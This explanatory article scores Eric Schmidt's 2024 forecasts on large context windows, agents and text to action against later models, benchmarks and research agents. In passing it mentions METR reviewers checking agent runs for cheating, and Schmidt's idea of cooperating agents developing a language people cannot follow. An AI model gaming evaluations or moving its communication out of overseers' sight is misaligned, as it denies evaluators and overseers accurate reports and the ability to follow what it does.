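# Eric Schmidt's 2024 predictions on context windows, AI agents and text to action

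## What Schmidt predicted in 2024, and how it can be scored

In April 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a class at Stanford University that artificial intelligence would gain very large context windows, agents and "text to action" within the next year. He expected their combined effect on the world to exceed that of social media. The public first saw the talk four months later, in a video that was online for about a day. Schmidt discussed the same three developments in interviews during the rest of 2024 and often gave different dates for them.

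Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, served as executive chairman until 2018 and remained a technical adviser until February 2020 (Royle, 2024, *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt apologizes for remote-work rant against old employer*). He also had a financial interest in the forecast. He told the students that he invested in essentially everything because he could not tell who would win, and he mentioned stakes in Mistral, a French developer of AI models, and in several companies trying to make programmers more productive. More recently, he launched Bolt Data & Energy, which is developing power and data-centre campuses in West Texas (Fortune, 2026).

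A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at one time, so a window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory to carry out a task in many steps. "Text to action" is Schmidt's term for turning an instruction in ordinary language into a computer action, mainly by having the model write and run code.

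### The date of the talk

Schmidt spoke to the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's course on AI and the economy in the spring of 2024. The syllabus, Brynjolfsson's *The AI Awakening* (2024), lists Schmidt as the speaker for the second class, on 9 April. Brynjolfsson last updated the syllabus on 15 May, by which time he would have known of any change of speaker.

Details in the recording are consistent with Schmidt having spoken at the second class, around 9 April. Near the end, he urges the students to ask Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, about a business decision, and someone in the room says Hoffman is coming "two weeks from now". The syllabus listed Hoffman for 23 April. After Schmidt leaves, Brynjolfsson mentions a rule about using language models for assignments that he thinks he left out of "the first class".

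Stanford posted the video on its YouTube channel on Tuesday 13 August 2024. Royle gives the day of the week, and Futurism (2024) reproduced a social media post of 13 August that describes the talk as "posted today". In the talk, Schmidt blamed Google's loss of its lead in AI on working from home and a preference for work-life balance over winning. On 14 August he told the Wall Street Journal that he had misspoken. Stanford took the video down at his request after it had received more than 40,000 views.

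Schmidt gave the lecture in April and the video was uploaded in August, as Lee's *Ex-Google CEO walked back claims that remote work is hurting Google* correctly reports. Because the remarks became news in August, some reporters misdated the talk. Quartz put it in July, and Tech.co's *Google Employees Hit Back at Ex-Boss's Remote Work Slam* put it on the Wednesday of that August week. The error matters here because it adds three or four months to the deadline for a forecast about "the next year".

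### What he said at Stanford

The official video is gone, so the talk circulates as copies and transcripts. Speech-recognition software produced most of the transcripts, and they are garbled in places. One quotes Schmidt defining an agent as "an LLM state in memory", but he probably said "state and memory" (an LLM is a large language model). In the same transcript he offers to "review" which three leading models he means, while in Scraps from the Loft's *The Impact of AI Advancements* he refuses to name them. The Scraps from the Loft version helpfully labels the speakers, but it also mixes a YouTube host's comments in with the answers.

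The forecast itself is the same across the transcripts. Brynjolfsson opened by asking for Schmidt's short-term view of AI. In the version that the podcast Arguing Agile replayed, he recalled that Schmidt had defined the short term as "the next year or two". That range therefore came up before Schmidt had made any prediction in class. Schmidt asked the students to define a million-token context window, an agent and text to action, and then gave a forecast with a single deadline for all three. "In the next year," he said, "you're going to see very large context windows, agents, and text-to-action."

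Schmidt then discussed context windows, agents and text to action in turn, ending with an imagined command to build a copy of TikTok. Brynjolfsson asked whether all this would happen within the next year or two, and Scraps from the Loft gives Schmidt's answer as "Very soon." Schmidt added that he was "quite convinced" that "the union of those three things" would make up the next wave.

These phrases imply slightly different deadlines. "In the next year" is Schmidt's own wording and the strictest. With "very soon", he neither accepted nor corrected the looser range in the question, though he would probably have said so if he thought two years was too short. The "next wave" has no date of its own, so its deadline can only be inferred from the exchange just before it.

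Schmidt did not say how many tokens he meant by "very large". A few minutes earlier in the discussion, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was said to be at 200,000 tokens and on its way to a million. One speaker said of another developer that "they're going to 10", presumably ten million. It is therefore reasonable to read "very large" as a million tokens or more.

Later, answering a student, Schmidt brought up chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out before or while it answers. He said "people believe" that models would generate a thousand such steps "in the next few years". He was passing on an opinion in the field, with a longer and vaguer time frame. He had also warned the class at the start that AI was changing so fast that he needed a new speech about every six months.

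### His other statements in 2024

On 21 May 2024, six weeks after the class, the magazine Noema published Gardels's interview with Schmidt, *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*. Schmidt listed much the same three developments and said they would profoundly change the world in "three or four years". He based the figure on the pace of releases, roughly a new model every year to 18 months.

Within that frame, he gave each development its own timing. He went further on context windows than he had at Stanford, saying that "this year" people were "inventing a context window that is infinitely long". A research result by the end of December 2024 would satisfy that wording, which doesn't require a release. He said recipes of 1,000 steps for problems in medicine, materials and climate would take five years. Text to action was "already beginning to happen", a claim about May 2024 that sets no deadline.

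Schmidt's timeline for agents is less clear. He first described an agent as a language model that can learn something new, then moved on to agents that work together and perhaps develop a language people cannot follow. When Gardels asked how far off that future was, Schmidt replied that agents "with the capacity I've described" would occur in the next few years, and that "this new world" would be here within five years, not ten. It is unclear from the interview which kind of agent he meant. If he meant the single agent that learns, he had pushed back the forecast he made at Stanford, but if he meant the cooperating agents, he was predicting something more ambitious and the Stanford deadline still stands. Noema also edited the interview for clarity and brevity, so its exact phrasing deserves less weight than the recording's.

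Much of the remaining conflict between Schmidt's April and May predictions disappears if we distinguish when a product arrives from when it has an effect. At Stanford, he said when people would "see" the three things, but not when companies would deliver them "at scale". In Noema, he said when the world would change. A product can go on sale within a year and take several more years to change much.

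In the autumn Schmidt often talked about agents while promoting *Genesis*, a book on AI that he wrote with Craig Mundie and the late Henry Kissinger. He was clearest about timing in Thoman's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt on AI* (2024), a podcast episode of 23 November, where he said that agents looked like the next big step and that he expected extremely powerful systems "once agents are generally available, which will take a few years". Less than five months remained before the one-year mark. General availability is a higher bar than people being able to "see" agents, but the remark is still hard to reconcile with a confident belief that agents would arrive by the following April. He was more satisfied with progress on code, and said a computer could probably already write it as well as, or better than, a lot of programmers.

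Three weeks later, in PBS's *Are We Ready for the AI Revolution?* (2024), Schmidt named agents and computers' ability to write code as two big things "happening right now" in the industry. He gave no deadline for either. Context windows, which were first on his list in April and May, do not come up in either conversation.

Schmidt gave no dates in two other appearances. Princeton University's *Eric Schmidt '76 shares AI insights in McCosh 50 book launch conversation* (2024), a news report on a talk of 20 November, quotes him as saying that the "agentic revolution" would come next. In a mid-December television interview, quoted in Fox Business' *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt calls for 'unplugging' AI systems*, he said that computers would "soon" be running on their own and deciding what they wanted to do. He also spoke elsewhere that season, so he may have given a firmer date.

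### Rules for scoring

Schmidt's predictions can be scored against two deadlines, counted from 9 April 2024, the day he spoke. The first is one year later, 9 April 2025, based on his own wording. The second, more generous deadline is two years later, 9 April 2026, based on the range that Brynjolfsson put to him and he did not dispute. A prediction that came true between the two deadlines was late by the first and on time by the second.

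Since most people first heard the forecast in August, some will prefer to count from the upload, which moves the marks to 13 August 2025 and 13 August 2026. This gives Schmidt four more months, but a product launched in June 2024 would no longer count as a successful prediction because it existed before the upload. Scorers should note any verdict that changes with the starting date.

Schmidt was partly describing the present. He cited companies that were already lengthening their context windows and people who were "now building" agents. At a hackathon, he had seen a team tell a model to fly a drone between two towers, and the model wrote the Python code and flew the drone in a simulator. Each of the three predictions therefore has to be scored separately, on the progress made between April 2024 and the deadline.

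The score also depends on what counts as arrival. It could mean a demonstration, which works at least once in conditions its makers choose; a product on sale, which outsiders can use on their own problems; or reliable use, where the system succeeds often enough for people to depend on it, preferably according to someone other than the seller. A demonstration could satisfy "You're going to see", but demonstrations already existed when Schmidt spoke, so on that reading he predicted nothing. A product on sale is the fairest test of the sentence.

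Reliable use is the right test for his larger claims. He promised a programmer who "actually does what you want". When a student asked whether getting AI to do that was a problem, he replied that one had to assume fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and "tests for efficacy", meaning some way of knowing that the system had succeeded. A coding product that usually fails could therefore meet the deadline for text to action but fall well short of what he described to the class.

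The union of the three capabilities is a separate claim. It requires a single system in which a long context window, an agent and code writing work together, so three separate products would not meet it. The statements from May and November keep their own deadlines, and a slower date given later does not extend the April deadline.

| Claim | Where he made it | His words on timing | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
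| Very large context windows | Stanford, 9 April 2024 | "In the next year"; "Very soon" | 9 April 2025; 9 April 2026 on the looser reading |
| Agents | Stanford | The same | The same |
| Text to action | Stanford | The same | The same |
| The union of the three | Stanford | "The next wave" | None stated; 9 April 2026 from the context |
| A thousand steps of chain of thought | Stanford, as what "people believe" | "In the next few years" | No firm date |
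| An infinitely long context window, as an invention | Gardels, 21 May 2024 | "This year" | 31 December 2024 |
| The three developments profoundly change the world | Gardels | "Three or four years" | May 2027 to May 2028 |
| Agents "with the capacity I've described" | Gardels | "In the next few years" | No firm date; May 2029 for the "new world" |
| 1,000-step recipes for important problems | Gardels | "In five years" | May 2029 |
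| Text to action under way | Gardels | "Already beginning to happen" | None; a claim about May 2024 |
| Agents generally available | Thoman, 23 November 2024 | "A few years" | No firm date; three years would be November 2027 |

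## Context windows: from one million tokens to "infinitely long"

Very large context windows went on sale within a year of Schmidt's talk, but Google had announced such a window two months before he spoke. In May 2024 he made the bolder claim that people were inventing an "infinitely long" window. Researchers had published a method of that kind by then, but no leading developer has announced a product based on it. Models also use long texts less reliably than their advertised windows suggest.

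### Why long context is costly

Schmidt told the class he was "shocked that context windows get this long", because they are "hard to serve, hard to calculate". The difficulty comes from attention, which a model uses to relate each token to the others. For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the key of every earlier token, and each comparison sets how much of the earlier token's value enters the calculation. Doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A million tokens require about half a trillion comparisons in each attention head, and a large model has many heads in each layer.

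Memory is the other cost. To avoid repeating work, the model keeps the key and value of every token it has read. The space this takes, in bytes, is:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, for each token. One user's request of a million tokens needs about 330 GB, on top of the space for the model itself. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when Schmidt spoke, has 80 GB of memory.

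Some designs need far more memory. *Leave No Context Behind* (Munkhdalai, Faruqui and Gopal, 2024) cites 3 TB for a model with 500 billion parameters handling 512 requests of 2,048 tokens each. That is nine times the memory of the worked example, also for about a million tokens in total.

Models take longer to start answering long prompts, and some providers charge more per token for them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, the model took about 15 seconds to start answering a prompt of 128,000 tokens and about a minute for one of a million. OpenAI added no surcharge for long prompts, but Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025) lists an input price of $3 per million tokens, rising to $6 for prompts over 200,000 tokens because they need more computation.

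Schmidt's example was to give a model 20 books and ask what was in them. If each book has 80,000 to 100,000 words, 20 books are about 2.1 to 2.7 million tokens. That is more than twice the million-token window he had asked the students to define, which would hold only seven to nine books.

### Window sizes before and after the talk

Context windows grew very quickly before April 2024. The timeline in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) begins with GPT-3 at 2,048 tokens in May 2020 and lists GPT-4 Turbo at 128,000 in November 2023. Three months later, Pichai and Hassabis announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Our next-generation model*. Its standard window was 128,000 tokens, but a limited group of developers and business customers could try a million in a private preview, and Google had tested ten million in research. In Google's *What is a long context window?*, the researcher Nikolay Savinov recalls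 that the team first aimed for 128,000 tokens and that he suggested a million to set an ambitious target.

Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 with a 200,000-token window. AIwire (2024) reported at the time that all three Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens, and that Anthropic might offer the larger window to select customers. A well-informed listener at Stanford could therefore have known that million-token windows worked and that at least two companies had them.

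The open question was whether ordinary customers would get million-token windows, and they did within weeks of Schmidt's prediction. At its developer conference in May 2024, Google (2024) put the million-token window into Gemini Advanced, its consumer subscription, and offered developers two million tokens in a private preview. If "very large" means a million tokens or more, Schmidt's forecast had come true by the one-year mark. The same is true if the year is counted from the August upload. The Gemini launch had already happened by then, but Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all released million-token models in the year that followed.

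| Date | Model | Window in tokens | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, private preview | 1,000,000 | Before the talk |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | 200,000 | Before the talk |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, for consumers | 1,000,000 | Within the first year |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 advertised | Four days before the one-year mark |
| 14 April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 1,047,576 | Five days after the one-year mark |
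| 12 August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, public beta | 1,000,000 | Four months after the one-year mark |
| February 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 2,000,000 | Before the two-year mark |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,000,000 | Before the two-year mark |

The starting date matters more for the claims about individual companies. The class heard that Anthropic was "going to a million" and that OpenAI had "a similar goal". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*), and Claude Sonnet 4 got its million-token window on 12 August 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context*). Both companies missed the one-year mark if the year runs from the class, OpenAI by five days. If it runs from the upload, both made it, though Anthropic had only one day to spare and at first offered the window only to customers on its higher usage tiers. Both were well within two years.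 It would be harsh to call either claim a miss, since nobody in the room gave a date for OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

The remark that "they're going to 10" is harder to judge because the recording is unclear. It probably refers to Google, which had just reported tests at ten million tokens. If so, the prediction failed, as Google does not appear to have released a window of that size by either mark. Birmingham (2024), in *Ex-Google chief Eric Schmidt says AI's impact over two years will be profound*, took the remark to be about language models in general. In that case, the prediction could count as correct because Meta advertised a ten-million-token window for Llama 4 Scout, a model anyone could download.

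However, Scout's ten-million-token window was largely nominal. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the company trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and relied on the model's design to handle longer ones. As evidence, Meta offered a test of finding hidden facts and a measure of how well Scout predicted computer code across ten million tokens. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* (2025) reported that, on the day of release, companies hosting the model allowed only 128,000 or 328,000 tokens. Those limits may have reflected early problems, but Meta's own sample code gave a maximum of 1.4 million tokens on a server with eight H100 chips, about a seventh of the advertised figure.

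Apart from Scout, the largest windows hardly grew after Schmidt spoke. Google was offering two million tokens to some developers in May 2024, and xAI's Grok 4.20 had the same limit in February 2026. The main change was that million-token windows went from one company's preview to a common feature.

### The "infinitely long" window

Schmidt told Gardels that an endless window mattered because a user could feed each answer back in and ask the next question. His example was a recipe for a drug, where the system lists the materials to buy, the user replies that they have bought them, and the system gives the next step. Such a conversation can go on indefinitely, and with ordinary attention the memory it needs keeps growing.

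Munkhdalai and two colleagues at Google had published a possible solution in April 2024, the month before the interview. Their method, Infini-attention, cuts a text into segments, of 2,048 tokens in their experiments. Within a segment, the model uses ordinary attention. When it moves on, it adds the old keys and values to a table of numbers whose size never changes:

new memory = old memory + σ(K)ᵀV

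K and V hold the segment's keys and values, and σ is a function that makes the keys positive. The model multiplies each key by its value and adds the result to the table, so that a query similar to the key can later retrieve something close to the value. It divides what it retrieves by a running total of the keys to keep the numbers in scale. A learned setting in each head then controls how much the model draws on this memory and on the current segment.

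With a head size of 128, the compressed memory and its running total take 128 × 128 + 128 = 16,512 numbers per head. Ordinary attention stores 256 numbers per token in each key-value head, so the compressed memory takes as much room as about 65 tokens. In the worked example, storage falls from 330 GB to 21 MB plus the space for the current segment. The model can accept text without limit, but it has to compress everything it has read into the same small table, so details will become less distinct.

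Munkhdalai and colleagues tested the method on small models. They hid a number in up to a million tokens of repeated filler ("The grass is green. The sky is blue.") and asked a model with one billion parameters to recall it. Before training on the task, the model usually failed unless the number was near the end. At a million tokens, the basic version scored 8% for numbers near the start and 98% for those near the end. After 400 steps of training on texts of only 5,000 tokens, it scored at least 94% at every position. The longest test texts were 200 times the length of the training texts, but repetitive filler is about the easiest text to compress. A model with eight billion parameters also summarised books of up to 500,000 tokens, scoring 18.5 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, against 17.2 for the best earlier system in the comparison.

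Schmidt's claim holds as a prediction about what would be invented, although the paper was already out when he made it. Users, however, have not got what he described. Google called infinite context its "ultimate goal" in May 2024, and Meta called it a long-term goal in April 2025. The model-sharing company Hugging Face headed its 2024 account of Infini-attention "A failed experiment", but also gave reasons to keep trying. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, a paper from November 2026, cites that account, and its title suggests that standard models still lacked unbounded context. Related methods have had more success. Kimi Linear, a released model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a fixed-size memory in most of its layers but keeps ordinary attention in the rest.

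*The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026) treats a finite context window as a physical constraint that engineers can relax but never remove. This is right about how much text a model can retain, because a memory of fixed size cannot preserve an endless text in full. It is too strong as a claim about how much text a model can accept, since Infini-attention has no upper limit on input length.

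### Summaries and notes as a substitute

Developers have mostly worked around the limit with software outside the model. When a long task has nearly filled the window, the program running the model prompts it to summarise the work so far, deletes the old text and continues from the summary. The model can also save notes to files, such as a list of decisions and unfinished jobs, and reread them when needed. Long-running agents depend on both techniques.

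These techniques serve much of the purpose Schmidt described. Someone following his drug recipe needs to know which steps are finished and what comes next, and a page of notes can record that after 1,000 steps as well as after ten. Schmidt deserves credit for the use he had in mind, but the techniques should not count as an infinitely long context window, because in a true window every earlier word can affect the next answer. A summary keeps only the details the model selected as important at the time, and if a discarded detail turns out to matter at step 900, the summary may give no sign that anything is missing. Files are safer because they preserve the original text, but that text helps only if the model looks it up.

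### How much of the window is usable

Schmidt admitted that a model given 20 books "forgets the middle". When he spoke, models were already getting better at finding a single fact in a long text. Researchers usually measure this with the needle-in-a-haystack test, hiding one sentence in the text and asking about it. Pichai and Hassabis reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the sentence 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 found it at every position.

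The test is easy, though, because the question often shares words with the hidden sentence. NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, removes those shared words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text includes a sentence saying that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with Dresden. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives NoLiMa scores for two small Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. Larger models would probably do better, but these two lost more than half their accuracy at a small fraction of a million tokens.

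OpenAI's MRCR test makes the task harder in another way, by hiding several near-identical items. A long conversation contains up to eight matching requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third poem about tapirs. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 80% to about 50% on very long texts. A lawyer using a model to compare drafts of a contract would face much the same problem.

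*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) provides the broadest evidence from around the two-year mark. It tested 26 models at eight input lengths, from 8,000 to a million tokens, on tasks that included retrieval, reasoning, question answering and understanding code. Each model got one overall score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million. The second score was 24.3% lower on average.

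| Model | Score up to 128,000 tokens | Score up to 1 million tokens | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.9 | 25.8% |

Scores on some tasks fell much further than the overall scores. On the eight-item version of MRCR, Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 85.0 to 49.7 and GPT-5.2 from 88.2 to 47.3. These figures are averages over all lengths, so results at a full million tokens were probably worse. But Huang and colleagues cut out the middle of any text that was too long for a model, so some of the average decline reflects short windows more than poor use of long ones. By spring 2026, the best models could use most of a million-token window for many kinds of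 work, but they were still unreliable at picking out one of several similar passages.

Performance depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that several leading models did well on its basic tasks, most of them 128,000 tokens long, but that performance "uniformly crashes" as the tasks get harder. Models can also make up more answers when the text is longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Llama 4 Scout, which is advertised as handling ten million tokens, made up answers about things absent from the documents 44% of the time at the shorter length and 52% at the longer.

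By October 2026, leading models had almost mastered simple recall. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it ran at 512,000 tokens. These models did far worse when they had to work out an answer from the whole text because it was not stated anywhere. In one task, the model reads a long series of cup swaps and reports where the balls have ended up. On this and two similar tasks, the leading models often did no better than simple baselines such as guessing. Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code, which would have made the cup problem trivial, so an agent with its usual tools should do better. They also prepared texts of a million tokens but did not run them, because the models needed room in their windows to reason. This suggests the windows of leading models were still close to a million tokens,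 two and a half years after Schmidt's talk.

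## Agents: systems that carry out tasks and learn

Agents that carry out tasks on a computer went on sale within a year of Schmidt's talk, so he was right about the simplest kind. He also described agents that learn something new, test it and add it to what they know. Research systems now do parts of this, usually with people running the laboratory tests. Commercial agents mostly store what they learn in notes, and the underlying model stays the same until its developer replaces it.

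### What Schmidt meant by an agent

Schmidt defined agents in three ways in the spring of 2024. In class, he summed up a student's attempted definition as something that does some kind of task. He then defined an agent as a language model with state and memory. State is a record of how far a task has progressed, and memory is what carries over to later work. A few minutes later he described agents that read chemistry, discover its principles, test them and "add that back into their understanding". He gave Gardels this last definition in May.

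Programs that met the first definition already existed. AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, came out in March 2023. State and memory add little to that definition, since any agent needs a record of its progress to choose the next step. Memory across conversations also arrived roughly on time. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a store of facts about each user in 2024, and on 10 April 2025, a day after the one-year mark, let it draw on all past chats. An agent that learns is much harder to build.

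### Agents that carry out tasks

The program that runs an agent first sends the model the user's goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a way to run code. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and what to do with it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and sends everything back to the model, which outputs the next step. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost. In a computer-use agent, the tools are a mouse and keyboard. The model receives a screenshot, outputs an instruction to click at a certain point, and receives a new screenshot.

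Anthropic released a test version of its computer use feature to developers on 22 October 2024, about six months after the talk. On 23 January 2025, OpenAI released Operator to American subscribers paying $200 a month. Operator used a web browser to fill in forms and place orders. In February, OpenAI released deep research, which searches the web and writes a report. Fortune (2025) reported that it took 5 to 30 minutes to answer a question and scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of over 3,000 expert-level questions.

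All three came out before the one-year mark, so Schmidt's forecast was right if the test is whether a product was on sale. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator with deep research, came out on 17 July 2025, too late to count towards the forecast.

These early products were unreliable. OSWorld, a benchmark that Xie, Zhang and colleagues published two days after Schmidt's talk, has 369 tasks in real desktop software, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. After each attempt, a script checks whether the computer is in the right state. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks before completed 72.4% of them.

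| Date | System | OSWorld score |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best system in the original paper | 12.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps |
| January 2025 | The model behind Operator | 38.1% |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% |

The developers reported their own scores from October 2024 onwards, and the last two scores come from a corrected version of the test, so small differences mean little. The overall rise is too large for these two factors to explain. Near the one-year mark, OpenAI's agent failed about six tasks in ten. By the two-year mark, the best model had outscored the students.

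### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, called the 50% time horizon, three weeks before the one-year mark. It is the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon is not how long an agent works.

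METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience, on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length, and uses expert estimates where it has no reliable timings. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

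chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is one half) and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a b of about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete roughly a quarter of eight-hour tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore fails many shorter tasks and completes some longer ones.

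| Model | When METR reported it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week |

AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, sets out to explain the December figure. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is much less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives it a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. By May 2026 METR was warning that any value above 16 hours was unreliable, and in November it published a new version with longer tasks. The latest value in the table comes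 from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information and gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

METR also changed its tasks in January 2026, so the rows are not strictly comparable. It re-estimated 14 models at that point, and the new values generally fell within the old margins of error (METR, 2026).

Other checks suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve a model's horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, which makes progress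 across that range look more impressive than it was. The gains since Schmidt's one-year mark all lie above 30 minutes, where human time is a better guide to difficulty.

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, which is about a working week. By early March she thought her software forecasts were much too conservative.

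### Agents that learn

Schmidt's example of an agent that learns was ChemCrow. He told the class that a foundation he had set up was funding a nonprofit, and that "they" ran ChemCrow to generate hypotheses about proteins. A laboratory tested the hypotheses overnight, he said, "and then it learns". He was probably describing the plans of FutureHouse, a research nonprofit that he funds and that one of ChemCrow's developers helped found.

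In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024), Bran, Cox and colleagues described ChemCrow, which connects GPT-4 to 18 tools, including ones that look up molecules, predict reactions and check for hazards. Given a goal such as making an insect repellent, ChemCrow found a suitable molecule, planned its synthesis and sent the instructions to a robotic laboratory, correcting them when the robot's software rejected them. It made the repellent and three catalysts. It also helped chemists find a new coloured compound by fitting a statistical model to existing data and proposing a candidate, which the chemists then made and measured. GPT-4 did not change during these experiments, so ChemCrow did not learn chemistry in the sense Schmidt described.

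FutureHouse came closer with Robin, which Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues described in May 2025. They asked Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After searching the literature, Robin proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris and suggested drugs to try. People tested the drugs on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the results and used them to propose a second round. The second round identified ripasudil, a drug already approved in Japan for glaucoma. Robin completed the cycle of hypothesis, test and revision about a month after the one-year mark, though people did the laboratory work and nobody had yet shown that the drug helps patients with the disease.

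Kosmos, a successor from the FutureHouse spin-off Edison Scientific, works on data that scientists supply and does no laboratory tests. According to Mitchener and colleagues (2025), in a run of up to 12 hours Kosmos reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of analysis code. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in its reports accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements drawn from data analysis but only 57.9% for those that interpreted several findings together, the task that most resembles learning a new principle.

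Both systems keep their findings as text or data outside the model, like the notes that long-running agents save to files. The findings can be used immediately, and a person can inspect or correct them, but this kind of learning doesn't help much with skills that are hard to put into words.

The alternative is to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. When a model keeps updating its weights as it works, researchers call this continual learning. Training on new material can damage older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The developer would also have to keep testing the model for safety as it changed. Commercial examples are limited. In September 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor said that several times a day it retrained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using records of which suggestions people accepted. That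 improves one shared model at one narrow job, which is much less than an agent would need to master a new subject for its user.

Continual learning does not appear to have become a standard feature of general-purpose agents by late 2026. Evaluators were still testing fixed, numbered releases in November. On Schmidt's strictest definition, then, the agents he forecast were not on general sale by either mark. If an agent's notes count as adding knowledge, such agents had reached research laboratories by the two-year mark.

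AI has nevertheless begun to contribute to the training of later models. Schmidt raised this possibility with Gardels as "recursive self-improvement", meaning a model that runs on its own and keeps getting smarter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up that company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment also describes a company that learns with the help of agents, while people still decide what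 goes into the next model.

### A thousand steps

The thousand-step forecast that Schmidt passed on to the class came true quickly if a step is just a sentence of reasoning. In May 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its updated R1 model averaged 23,000 tokens, or roughly a thousand sentences, per problem in a mathematics competition. But Schmidt compared the steps to a recipe that someone can follow and then check for the correct outcome, so the steps also have to be right.

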